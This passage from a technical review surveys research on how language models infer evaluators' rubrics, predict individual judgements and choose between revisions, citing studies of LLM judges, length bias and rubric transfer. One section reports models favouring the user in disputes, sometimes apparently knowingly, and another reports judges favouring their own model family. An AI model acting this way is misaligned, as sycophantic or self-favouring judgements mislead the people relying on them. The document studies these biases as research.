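The expectation is high when the writer's rubrics lead the judge to the observed preference. The KL term measures how far the writer's rubrics have moved from those it would have produced before training, $\rho_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracting it discourages strange rubrics that still lead the judge to that preference. In practice, Li and colleagues replaced the logarithm with the simpler difference between the two scores and added a bonus for correctly formatted rubrics.

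In EvoLM, the same model writes the rubrics and the answers, and the preferred answer is one it produced under better conditions, such as later in training. The method therefore learns criteria that explain the model's own progress, not the preferences of an outside evaluator. A very small judge model using the learned rubrics ordered pairs of answers to health questions as expert rubrics did 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% using rubrics from GPT-4.1. On research questions the figures were 59.3% and 51.0%. Since chance is 50%, most of what the experts cared about was either missing from the learned rubrics or too hard for the judge to apply.

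### From comments

Unlike a preference, which only shows that one answer was better, a comment usually identifies what was wrong. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts with documents in which a reviewer has commented on particular passages. A language model reads the comments and writes a first rubric. Each item includes the conditions under which it applies, the concern to raise, how it differs from similar items, and past comments that illustrate it.

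To test the rubric, the model then uses it to predict the reviewer's comment on a given passage and lists the items it used. A judge model compares the prediction with the real comment and scores the match from 0 to 10, based on whether both raise the same concern in similar detail. In another call, the model revises the rubric based on the mismatches, adding items for concerns that the predictions missed and narrowing items that were applied too widely. After ten rounds, the researchers select the version that best predicts comments on a separate set of documents, and test it on documents that the method has not used.

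For one reviewer of research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine. An early item about overly broad research questions expanded to include questions without a unifying focus. A new item covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and another covered what the reviewer tended to praise.

Across nine tasks, the average match rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one, so most of the gain came from the initial reading of the comments. A general account of the reviewer's concerns was more useful than the reviewer's past comments on similar passages. Copying the comment on the most similar earlier passage scored 1.58, and giving the model three similar examples scored 3.97.

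The average overstates how well this works on real reviewers. In seven of the nine tasks, a language model wrote the comments from an existing rubric, so they were certain to have a consistent set of criteria behind them. On one of these seven, cybersecurity documents, the match rose from 1.18 to 7.43. On the two tasks with comments from people, it rose from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals, and the change for proposals was within the variation between runs. The model working out the criteria was also shown which passages had received a comment, so it did not have to predict where the reviewer would object.

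Yoshida and colleagues also used the inferred rubrics to revise deliberately poor drafts in six of the constructed tasks. After three rounds, drafts revised without a rubric satisfied an average of 3.41 more items of the real rubric than they had at the start, compared with 4.30 more for drafts revised with the refined rubric. The inferred rubrics made almost no difference in education and cybersecurity, even though the cybersecurity rubric had greatly improved the prediction of comments.

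### From success or failure alone

The least informative evaluator says only whether an attempt passed. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes a game of this kind, in which a player receives a paragraph and must rewrite it to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a metaphor. Each attempt scores +1 or −1, and the player gets up to five attempts per paragraph. The criterion stays the same throughout the game, so a player who finds it can satisfy it on the first attempt at each later paragraph. To find it, the player has to form a hypothesis, write a paragraph that tests it, and keep or drop it depending on the score.

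In their example, the paragraph says that the weather is nice today. The player tries the past tense and receives −1. It then adds a dash and a clause about going to the beach, receives +1, and concludes that the criterion is to include a dash. The conclusion is correct, but the evidence does not establish it. The successful rewrite was also longer and contained a personal remark, and either could have been the criterion. The player's next rewrite, about a sandwich, again adds a dash, more words and a personal remark, so another +1 would not show which of the three was the criterion. Adding only a dash would have been a better test.

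Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey studied Qwen3 8B's internal activity as it processed conversations from the game. To control when the player discovered the criterion, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write the player's part from a script that gave it the answer. They found a pattern in Qwen's activity that changed once a paragraph had met the criterion. The pattern distinguished the text before that point from the text after it almost perfectly, even for criteria they had not used to find it. This suggests that Qwen keeps track of whether it is succeeding. But because the player was given the answer, the game doesn't measure how well models find hidden criteria or how many attempts they would need.

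A pass or fail reply carries at most one bit of information. The game has 50 criteria, so even a player who had the full list would need six replies to be sure of identifying any one of them, since five replies can distinguish only 32 possibilities. Replies carry much less information when the evaluator applies many criteria. Suppose it applies ten, a draft has a 70% chance of meeting each, and it passes only drafts that meet all ten. The draft will fail about 97% of the time, so the model learns almost nothing from a failure. The average reply carries about 0.19 bits, and a failure does not show which criteria the draft missed.

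Measurements in *Seq@K* fit this. On a benchmark with detailed rubrics, models told only that they had failed fixed about as many unmet criteria as models that started again independently. Critiques from a model that could not see the rubric did no better, while critiques from one that could see it led to many more fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception in programming, where its solve rate was 17 to 26 percentage points higher with pass-or-fail replies than with the same number of independent attempts. A programmer can often work out why code failed by examining it, but an essay writer told only that the essay failed has no similar way to find the cause.

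### Rewriting a response to satisfy guessed criteria

Most of these tests check whether a rubric ranks existing answers correctly, but revision depends on whether satisfying the rubric will raise the evaluator's score. A rubric can rank answers correctly even if satisfying it does not raise the score. For example, students with tidy notebooks may get higher marks, but tidying one student's notebook will not raise that student's marks. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in training. A conventional reward model ranked answers correctly more often than the EvoLM rubrics on one benchmark (86.4% against 46.0%), but the model trained on its scores did worse on other tasks than the model trained with the rubrics (59.7% against 69.3%).

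Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested the effect on revision directly. They took 105 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which physicians wrote rubrics, with 15 questions from each of seven themes. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B each wrote a rubric from the question alone. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its answer as little as possible so that it would satisfy every item in a generated rubric, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the answer before and after on the physicians' rubric. The measure of transfer is

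$$Q = \frac{\text{expert criteria met after the edit} - \text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria unmet before}}.$$

If an answer met six of ten expert criteria before the edit and seven after it, $Q$ would be 1/4. Criteria that the edit breaks lower $Q$, so $Q$ is the expected gain, as defined in the earlier discussion of revision, divided by the number of criteria unmet at the start.

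Satisfying Claude Opus 5's rubrics gave a $Q$ of 11%. For the other two rubric writers the gain was not significantly above zero, and for Qwen3.8 27B there was no improvement. By the earlier accounting, if edits fixed 90% of the faults they aimed at and broke nothing, a gain of 11% would mean that Claude Opus 5 predicted only about 12% of the criteria the answer failed to meet. The true share is higher if the edits also did damage. Either way, the models missed most of the benefit they get from seeing an evaluator's actual criteria.

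More familiar measures had not revealed this. Skalnes and colleagues compared the wording of generated and expert items, and correlated the scores from the two kinds of rubric across a range of answers. On both measures, all three rubric writers appeared moderately good and mostly indistinguishable.

Making answers worse produced a very different result. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail every generated item, they also lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. The edits were much heavier in this direction, cutting the answers to 42% of their original length on average, and deleting more than half of an answer would hurt it under almost any rubric. But Skalnes and colleagues found a similar difference with much smaller edits that changed one criterion at a time. The expert score was unaffected for 82% to 87% of the generated items that an edit changed from failed to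 passed, but for only 47% to 57% of those changed from passed to failed.

Generated and expert rubrics therefore agree mainly about what a good answer already does. A capable model writing a health answer will usually include the obvious points, and a capable model writing a rubric will list the same ones. The expert criteria that the answer misses tend to be less obvious, and the rubric writer misses them too. This problem is likely to be worse when a model revises its own work using its own guesses about the evaluator, because it may overlook the same things when imagining the evaluator as it did when writing the draft.

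The finding comes from one subject and a small set of questions. Skalnes and colleagues found the same difference between improving and worsening answers with most of the other models they tried, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. The physicians' rubrics are also an imperfect standard, since physicians' answers scored higher on them than deliberately bad ones only about 60% of the time.

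Tkachenko and colleagues report more encouraging results. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5 9B on their generated rubrics for 1,204 HealthBench questions, and its score under the physicians' rubrics rose by 20.5% on 500 other questions. Both results can be right, because Qwen3.5 9B is a much weaker model than GPT-5.6 Terra and probably had more of the obvious points still to learn, and because the rubrics came from a larger model that had seen sample answers, including some by physicians. The drafts that Yoshida and colleagues improved using inferred criteria were also poor to begin with. If this explanation is correct, guessed criteria can help bring weak work up to a common standard but are less useful for finding what strong work still lacks. Nobody has yet tested this by having the same model edit weak and strong drafts using the same rubrics.

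### Common errors

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, uses a list of rubric faults that includes missing criteria, items that fail to separate good answers from bad ones, and several items that measure the same thing. A guess at an evaluator's criteria can have any of these faults, and it can also include criteria that the evaluator does not apply.

A missing criterion can be basic. In one RubricBench example, a user asks for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school. One response lists four suggestions and the other provides the revised text. The criteria that Sun and colleagues had learned favoured the suggestions for their clear bullet points, because no criterion covered whether the response had done the task. The human rubric included such a criterion and led to the right choice. Across all the pairs, the learned criteria and the human rubrics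 had almost the same accuracy but disagreed on more than a quarter of cases, so a guessed rubric with similar overall accuracy can still often mispredict what the evaluator would choose.

Invented criteria are harder to identify, because an item that is absent from the expert rubric may still be reasonable. The expert may have forgotten it, or may apply a looser version that the answer already meets. Yoshida and colleagues found that refining a rubric tended to recover more of the real criteria but also added a few more inappropriate ones. In another RubricBench example, the human rubric was at fault. The user wanted a short email saying they had no partners yet, but the rubric rewarded completeness and so favoured a longer email with topics the user had not asked for.

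Even correct criteria can mislead if their weights are wrong. Suppose a long answer is more detailed and better organised than a short one, but breaks the word limit. With equal weights, the long answer wins by two criteria to one, but an evaluator who gives the word limit three times the weight of each other criterion would choose the short one. When Sun and colleagues kept their selected criteria but weighted them all equally, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. No other change they tested lowered accuracy as much, and the learned criteria were then only about five points better than those the model wrote unaided. Repetition also distorts weights, since a rubric with three differently worded criteria for detail counts detail three times.

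Generic criteria can be fixed by making them specific, but a specific criterion may contain an error. Before training, 21.9% of the criteria written by Li and colleagues' model were bare labels such as "clarity". Training reduced this to 0.3% and raised the share of criteria that contained a specific expected value from 6.9% to 19.3%. For one geometry problem, the trained model put most of the weight on whether the answer gave a maximum area of 144. Even a very small judge can check this, but if the model had calculated the area wrongly, every correct answer would have lost marks.

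## Predicting the judgement on an output the evaluator has not seen

A model that knows an evaluator's criteria still has to predict how the evaluator would apply them to a new draft. Suppose the model knows that the doctor wants summaries to be complete, faithful and short, and it is considering a version that adds the missing drug allergy and cuts a paragraph of family history. It has to predict how the doctor would score this version compared with the old one. Models can often predict which kinds of text a group of people will prefer on average. They are much less accurate at predicting one person's judgement of one text, and they often fail to change a judgement when a small but important part of the text changes.

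### Measuring the accuracy of predictions

Let $\hat{s}_j(x, y)$ be the score that a model predicts the evaluator will give output $y$ on criterion $c_j$. *Agreement*, or accuracy, is the share of predictions that exactly match the evaluator's score or choice. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. *Rank correlation* measures only how similarly the two sets of scores order the outputs.

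These measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose the doctor gives four summaries scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. One model predicts 3, 4, 4 and 5. It never matches a score and has a mean absolute error of 1, but it puts the summaries in the right order. Another model predicts 3 every time. It matches half of the scores and has a mean absolute error of 0.5, but its predictions don't show which summary the doctor would prefer.

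To choose between a draft $y$ and a revision $y'$, a model needs the predicted difference in score, $\hat{s}_j(x, y') - \hat{s}_j(x, y)$. If its predictions are always one point too generous, it still gets every difference right, because the error is the same for both versions and cancels. A model that always predicts 3 will find no difference between any draft and its revision. The score itself matters when the model decides whether a draft is already good enough.

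A model's probability estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often the predicted judgements occur. For example, if a calibrated model gives each of 100 summaries a 70% chance of being accepted by a doctor, the doctor will accept about 70 of them. A well-calibrated model can leave a draft alone when the predicted improvement is too uncertain to justify the risk of making the draft worse.

A good average can also hide failure on the comparison that revision needs. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and compared its scores with reference scores. Across all the answers the correlation was 0.47, which looks respectable. Among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. The overall figure was higher because some prompts are easier than others, and GPT-5 and the reference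 scores agreed about which ones. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores, but they are no help in choosing between two answers to the same request. *Recovery* measures how much a judge helps with that choice:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{average quality of the judge's picks} - \text{average quality of random picks}}{\text{average quality of the best answers} - \text{average quality of random picks}}.$$

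GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.0% and picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. For this reason, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) calculates correlations separately for each request before averaging them.

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two-thirds of pairs the same one. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, recovery on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though the set included 500 very easy pairs. Among the pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 66.3% for the smallest differences in quality to 94.1% for the largest. A careful revision usually makes a small difference, so 66.3% is probably the better guide to how accurately a model can judge one.

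### Predicting individual people

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict the choices of particular people. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and chose reply A, reply B or neutral. Each criterion had 21 annotators, who made 100 judgements each. The annotators then watched replays of their sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers kept 60 of each person's judgements for testing and drew examples for the model from the other 40. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, predicted which reply they would choose.

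Without information about the person, the four models tested matched 45.2% of choices on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, compared with a third for random guessing. The best set-up that He and colleagues recommend gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of the person's past judgements with their spoken explanations. It matched 58.1% of choices on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which was 9.9 and 5.8 points better than the same model without these examples. Records of what people clicked and how long they read tended to make predictions worse. A person's own examples worked better than another annotator's, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models learned something about the individual.

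However, the predictions were not significantly more accurate than always guessing the person's most common choice. That guess would be useless for revision because it never changes with the draft. In about a fifth of the test cases, the person disagreed with the majority verdict on the pair. The method correctly predicted 36.7% of these choices on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. Always predicting the majority verdict would get none of them right, as He and colleagues point out, but random guessing would get a third.

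The models' average accuracy in predicting helpfulness judgements ranged from 38.6% for one annotator to 65.5% for another. They did worst on people who often chose neutral or often disagreed with the other annotators. Separate predictions would be most useful for these people, because what most readers like is a poor guide to what they like. He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so we don't know how accurate a perfect method could be. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

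Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, studied both groups and individuals. They used ratings from 321 Japanese high-school students, who had answered biology questions and rated feedback written by a language model from 1 to 3 on six criteria, including ease of understanding and trustworthiness. There were six types of feedback, including one that emphasised keywords and one that gave all the information needed for the right answer.

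For the group comparison, the researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of feedback type and criterion. GPT-5 put these 36 averages in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.64 and a mean absolute error of 0.39. A small model, Qwen3-VL 8B, had a smaller error, 0.24, but a rank correlation of only 0.06, so its scores were generally close to the students' but barely reflected which feedback they liked better. Describing students' personalities in the prompt reduced the error for all six models, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it also cut the rank correlation from 0.53 to 0.10.

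Predictions for individual students were much less accurate. Without examples of the student's earlier ratings, rank correlations were often around 0.1. Adding six examples improved every model's predictions, and the highest correlation was 0.48, from Gemini 3.5 Flash with a personality description. As in PersonaJudge, a person's past judgements helped, but much of what they would think remained unpredictable. The students' own ratings may also have been inconsistent, which would limit any model's accuracy.

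GPT-5 overestimated the students' average rating by at least a point in 65 combinations of feedback and criterion, and never underestimated it by that much. Of these 65, 29 involved the feedback that tried to cover everything. The models seemed to treat complete information as a sign of quality, even on criteria such as ease of understanding. Some also justified their ratings with evidence they had never received, such as agreement with what the teacher had said. A model that revised feedback using these predictions would probably make it longer than the students wanted.

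### Accuracy by criterion

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) examined such biases one criterion at a time in *PRIMEAPE*. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each of five criteria, they chose a response or declared a tie, and explained why. Twelve language models then judged the same pairs. The models gave their own verdicts instead of imitating a particular annotator, so the results show how wrong a model would be if it substituted its own judgement for a person's.

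Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and agreed with people 68.8% of the time. But guessing the most common human answer would have scored 66.0%, because people declared so many ties. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore also used macro-F1. For each possible verdict, the F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right, with recall $R$, the share of the human verdicts of that kind that the judge matched:

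$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Macro-F1 averages this over the three verdicts, so a judge that ignores rare verdicts gets a low score.

| Criterion | Ties among human verdicts (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7 | 58.5 |
| Naturalness | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4 | 53.2 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 46.1 |
| Overall quality | 13.8 | 49.1 |

The judges declared far fewer ties than people did. During revision, a model that made this mistake would predict an improvement or a new fault where the evaluator would see no difference.

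Ten of the twelve judges had a *length bias*, meaning that they chose the longer response more often than people did. On average they chose it in 64.9% of comparisons, and people in 60.2%. The difference was largest for naturalness, at 6.5 points, and smallest for relevance, at 1.4. For overall quality it was close to zero when the responses were similar in length, but 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause.

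*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model family more than people do. Mikhailov and colleagues found it in nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related writer they tested, with an excess of 5 to 11 points. On average it was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, and weakest for safety. This matters for revision because the model predicting the judgement has usually written the draft too.

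Asking several models for a prediction does not remove these errors. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people, and all five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. A convincing explanation does not make a verdict right either. When people read the explanation for a wrong verdict without seeing the responses, they identified the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2%. Only one person made the initial judgement on each pair in this dataset, although another reviewed it, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

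Predicting a preference is harder when the responses are matched on more obvious qualities. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses pairs of creative texts that have no serious errors and do not differ greatly in length. In each pair, at least two of three experts preferred the same text. Fourteen general language models chose the experts' favourite 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model trained specially to judge reached 81.8% in English, so the experts' preferences were at least partly predictable from the text.

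### Changing one feature of the output

All these tests compare predictions for texts that already exist and differ in many ways. Revision requires a prediction of what one particular change would do. To test this directly, take a draft $y$ that fails criterion $c_k$ and edit it as little as possible until it meets $c_k$. Call the result $y_{+k}$. The evaluator scores both versions on every criterion, and the effect on criterion $c_j$ is

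$$\Delta_j = s_j(x, y_{+k}) - s_j(x, y).$$

The model predicts each of these changes without seeing the evaluator's scores. $\Delta_k$ is the effect on the intended criterion, and the other values are side effects. If the edit adds the drug allergy to the doctor's summary, completeness should rise, conciseness may fall slightly, and faithfulness should stay the same. A model that predicts only that the new version is better might raise its predicted scores for all three.

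The test also needs edits that should not change the judgement, such as swapping two sentences, because otherwise a model could do well by predicting a change every time. Someone has to check that each edit does what it is meant to. Repeated scoring helps separate real effects from chance. Skalnes and colleagues, for example, had their judge model score each criterion three times and took the majority verdict.

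Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used minimal edits to test seven language models as judges of whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the style or wording. Others made the claim stronger or broader, and human annotators confirmed that these should change the verdict. The researchers adjusted each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict for at least 90% of the style and wording edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of those edits, but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that made the claim stronger or broader.

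Testing a judge requires measuring both how often it ignores harmless edits and how often it catches important ones. Without reading the text, a judge could score 100% on the first measure by never changing its verdict, or on the second by always changing it. Most earlier tests checked only whether judges ignored irrelevant changes, so a judge that missed important ones could still look reliable. The judges in this study were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened, such as from "this basin" to "all basins", than when it had been made more certain, such as from "may improve" to "substantially improves". A model that predicted a careful scientist's verdicts by judging the text itself would often miss the harm done by deleting a "may" to save space.

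Judges can also miss a change in the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small language model to reverse the meaning of criteria for health conversations while keeping the responses the same. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed every verdict, but the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases with one set of responses and 32.2% with another. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, the result suggests that a model given the right criteria may not apply them.

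Predicting side effects is harder still if a general impression of the text affects every score, which is known as a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in twelve models that scored essays on several traits. After a statistical adjustment, the remaining correlation between scores on different traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. Human raters showed halo effects too, but their figures changed so much with the method of adjustment that comparing them between studies means little.

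### Writing to earn a particular score

Having a model write a text to earn a chosen score also tests whether it can identify what drives that score. *Gumbel Machine*, the method for rewriting students' work to earn a different score, applies this test to one criterion at a time, using summaries by American schoolchildren and essays by university students learning English.

To preserve the student's style, the method uses the idea of fixed randomness that Chatzi and colleagues applied to a model's own output. A language model gives each possible next token $v$ a number $\ell_v$, called a logit. Adding random noise $g_v$ from a particular distribution and choosing the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. A student did not use this procedure, but the method can find noise values that would have made the model write the student's exact words.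 It then changes the target score in the prompt and chooses each new token by

$$y'_t = \arg\max_v (\ell'_v + \beta g_v),$$

where $\ell'_v$ are the logits under the new prompt. A larger $\beta$ keeps the rewrite closer to the student's text.

A separate scoring model, trained on human marks, then checks whether each rewrite gets its intended score. Quadratic weighted kappa measures the agreement between intended and assigned scores. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and it weights a two-point miss four times as heavily as a one-point miss. On the children's summaries, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18 when told only to make minimal edits and 0.67 with the full method. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, scored 0.34 with the simple instruction and 0.60 when also given examples of work at each score level.

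The biggest improvement came from training on pairs of real summaries, one that had earned the target score and one that had not. Training on student work without these contrasts left agreement close to zero. The small model therefore had to learn from actual marks what separates a 2 from a 4, because knowing the rubric was not enough. Reusing the noise kept the rewrites similar to the originals but did not make their scores more accurate.

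Four experienced English teachers also compared rewrites from the full method with those from the simple instruction. They judged the full method's rewrite closer to the student's work in 62% of the cases where they saw a difference, and when they judged it closer, they usually found it more useful too. The agreement figures cover only the criterion the rewrite was meant to change, so a rewrite that earned a 4 for language by losing some content would still count as a success.

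Models also have trouble predicting how a change would affect their own judgements. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven models to answer a question, then revise it so that their answer would change to a specified alternative. Each model then answered its revised question in a new conversation. In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to revise a problem about a care package to change the answer from 16 pounds to 25. It changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26.

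In tests without random sampling, a simple request for a revised mathematics problem produced the intended answer at most 13% of the time for any model. A two-step request, in which the model first identified the parts of the problem that had led to its answer and then changed only those, raised Mistral Small's success rate from 0% to 74%, but no other model exceeded 10%. Models succeeded much more often at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, where a few obvious words can reverse the answer. Letting the model see the earlier conversation also changed its answers, though not always towards the target. On the mathematics problems, Mistral Small's success rate rose from 0% to 86% with the simple request but fell from 74% to 1% with the two-step request. A model that checks its revision in the conversation where it planned the improvement could therefore get a misleading result.

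Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how large a change models estimated was needed to reverse their own predictions. In one task, models predicted whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected predictions for every combination of these features, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each one. When they asked OpenAI's o3 to change a house to reverse its prediction, it always succeeded but usually changed far more than necessary. When the change had to move the predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible value for every feature 46% of the time.

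Asking for the smallest sufficient change caused the opposite error. On a similar task about people's incomes, seven models' average success rate fell from 97% to 36%, because most of the changes were too small. The models made changes in the right direction but misjudged how large they needed to be. Inconsistent predictions did not explain the failures, since in a test on one model 91% of the unsuccessful changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. A revising model with this weakness might cut a summary by ten words when the doctor wanted it halved, or delete half of it when ten words would have been enough. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, but the more capable ones were not consistently better.

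### Asking a fresh copy instead of imagining

A model that has written a draft has information the evaluator lacks, such as the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence. It can try to disregard this information, or it can send the draft to a copy of itself that hasn't seen the earlier conversation. The copy judges the draft without the extra information, so the model doesn't have to imagine such a judgement.

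Christian and Mazor (2026) compared these approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also removed race and gender to find out what the model would decide without them. The table gives the average distance from that decision, measured in log-odds. A distance of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

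| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full case | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without them, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt to make the models disregard the information moved their decisions further from those they made without it, and directly asking them to imagine not knowing it moved their decisions furthest. Some instructions reduced the average advantage of one group over another, so again an average improved while individual predictions became less accurate. A large difference in log-odds does not always change the final answer, because a model may already be almost certain.

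The copy is designed to answer without the hidden information, but the model may not use its answer. When Christian and Mazor supplied the answer from a fresh copy, both models mostly followed it, which brought their decisions closer to the uninformed ones than any instruction did. When the models had to call the copy themselves, they did so in at most 35% of cases, even when instructed to disregard race and gender. GPT-4.1 removed explicit mentions of race and gender from its messages to the copy, but when told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in a third of those messages.

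The same study tested the models on 60 disputes, such as an argument between roommates about cleaning. The models always saw both sides' accounts, and the researchers varied which side was the user's. Both models strongly favoured the user on average. Telling GPT-4.1 not to do so made it favour the other side. The bias became much smaller but did not disappear when the models had the verdict of a copy that didn't know who the user was. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes favoured the user knowingly. The difference might also come from the same unintended bias, since the model making the final decision could still see which side was the user's.

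To predict the doctor's judgement, a model could give a fresh copy of itself only what the doctor would see, the doctor's criteria and some past judgements. This would keep the model's memory of writing the summary from affecting the prediction, but the copy would still share the original's preferences. The judges in PRIMEAPE had no memory of writing the responses either, and most still favoured long answers and answers from their own model family.

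## Revising when criteria pull against each other

After a model predicts how an evaluator would score several possible revisions, it still has to choose one, and often none is best on every criterion. Correcting a summary may make it longer, and quoting an angry speaker exactly may make it more toxic. In Constitutional AI, successive rewrites made replies less harmful but also less helpful. In experiments with summaries, revising for faithfulness alone made them less complete, while feedback on several criteria at once improved them on every criterion. But revising for completeness alone did almost as well, probably because completeness was what the drafts lacked most.

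### Rules for combining criteria

Let $Y$ be the set of versions the model is considering, including the unrevised draft. The simplest rule gives each criterion a weight $w_j$ for its importance and chooses the version with the highest weighted sum of predicted scores:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_j w_j\, \hat{s}_j(x, y).$$

Under this rule, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable if the doctor would accept a slightly longer summary to get a more complete one. It is less suitable for toxicity, because a very useful text could get the highest score despite containing serious abuse.

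A rule with minimum levels prevents this. It first discards every version that falls below a minimum $m_k$ on a protected criterion $c_k$, then applies the weighted sum to the rest:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_j w_j\, \hat{s}_j(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{s}_k(x, y) \geq m_k \text{ for each protected criterion } c_k.$$

For example, a publisher might discard every version with a predicted toxicity above 0.5, however good it is in other ways. If no version remains, the model has to write another one.

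A limit on average toxicity can still allow rare but very toxic outputs. Suppose 95 of 100 replies have a toxicity of 0.02 and the other five have 0.9. The overall average is 0.064, but the worst five average 0.9. This worst-case average is called conditional value at risk. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used it in training and found that their models became better at avoiding toxic outputs while remaining effective at their tasks. A model choosing between revisions could similarly reject any version with more than a small chance of being very toxic.

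When the model does not know the weights, it can still rule out some versions. One version *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An evaluator who cares about every criterion would prefer the dominating version whatever the weights. The versions that no other version dominates make up the *Pareto front*. This front usually contains several versions, and to choose between them the model needs weights, minimum levels for the criteria, or an answer from the evaluator.

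Some versions on the Pareto front never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose three versions score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria. Neither of the others dominates the balanced version, but for any weights that add up to 1, it scores 0.45 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more. A rule that requires at least 0.4 on both criteria would choose the balanced version.

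### Choosing between four versions of a summary

Suppose a model has to summarise a public meeting at which residents insulted a hospital's managers. The evaluator scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and weights faithfulness at 0.5, conciseness at 0.3 and toxicity at 0.2. Lower toxicity is better, so the weighted sum uses 1 minus the toxicity score. The table gives invented scores that the evaluator would award if it read every version of the summary.

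| Version | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Toxicity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.770 |
| Rewrite with long quotations | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| Rewrite with errors corrected | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.855 |
| Short rewrite | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.825 |

A model that revised for faithfulness alone would choose the rewrite with long quotations, which the evaluator would rate below the original draft. If it predicted all three scores correctly, it would choose the corrected rewrite, which is almost as faithful, much shorter and far less toxic. Adding a toxicity limit of 0.5 leads to the same choice. The short rewrite dominates the draft, but no version dominates any of the three rewrites, so all three are on the Pareto front, including the one with long quotations.

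A modest prediction error can reverse the choice. If the model predicts a faithfulness of 0.85 for the short rewrite instead of 0.75, the short rewrite's weighted sum rises to 0.875, above that of the corrected rewrite. Any overestimate above 0.06 would reverse the order. Errors this large are common. When GPT-5 predicted how groups of students would rate feedback, its average error was about a fifth of the scale. A mistake about the weights can also reverse the choice. If the model swaps the weights for faithfulness and conciseness, the short rewrite scores 0.855 and the corrected rewrite scores 0.825.

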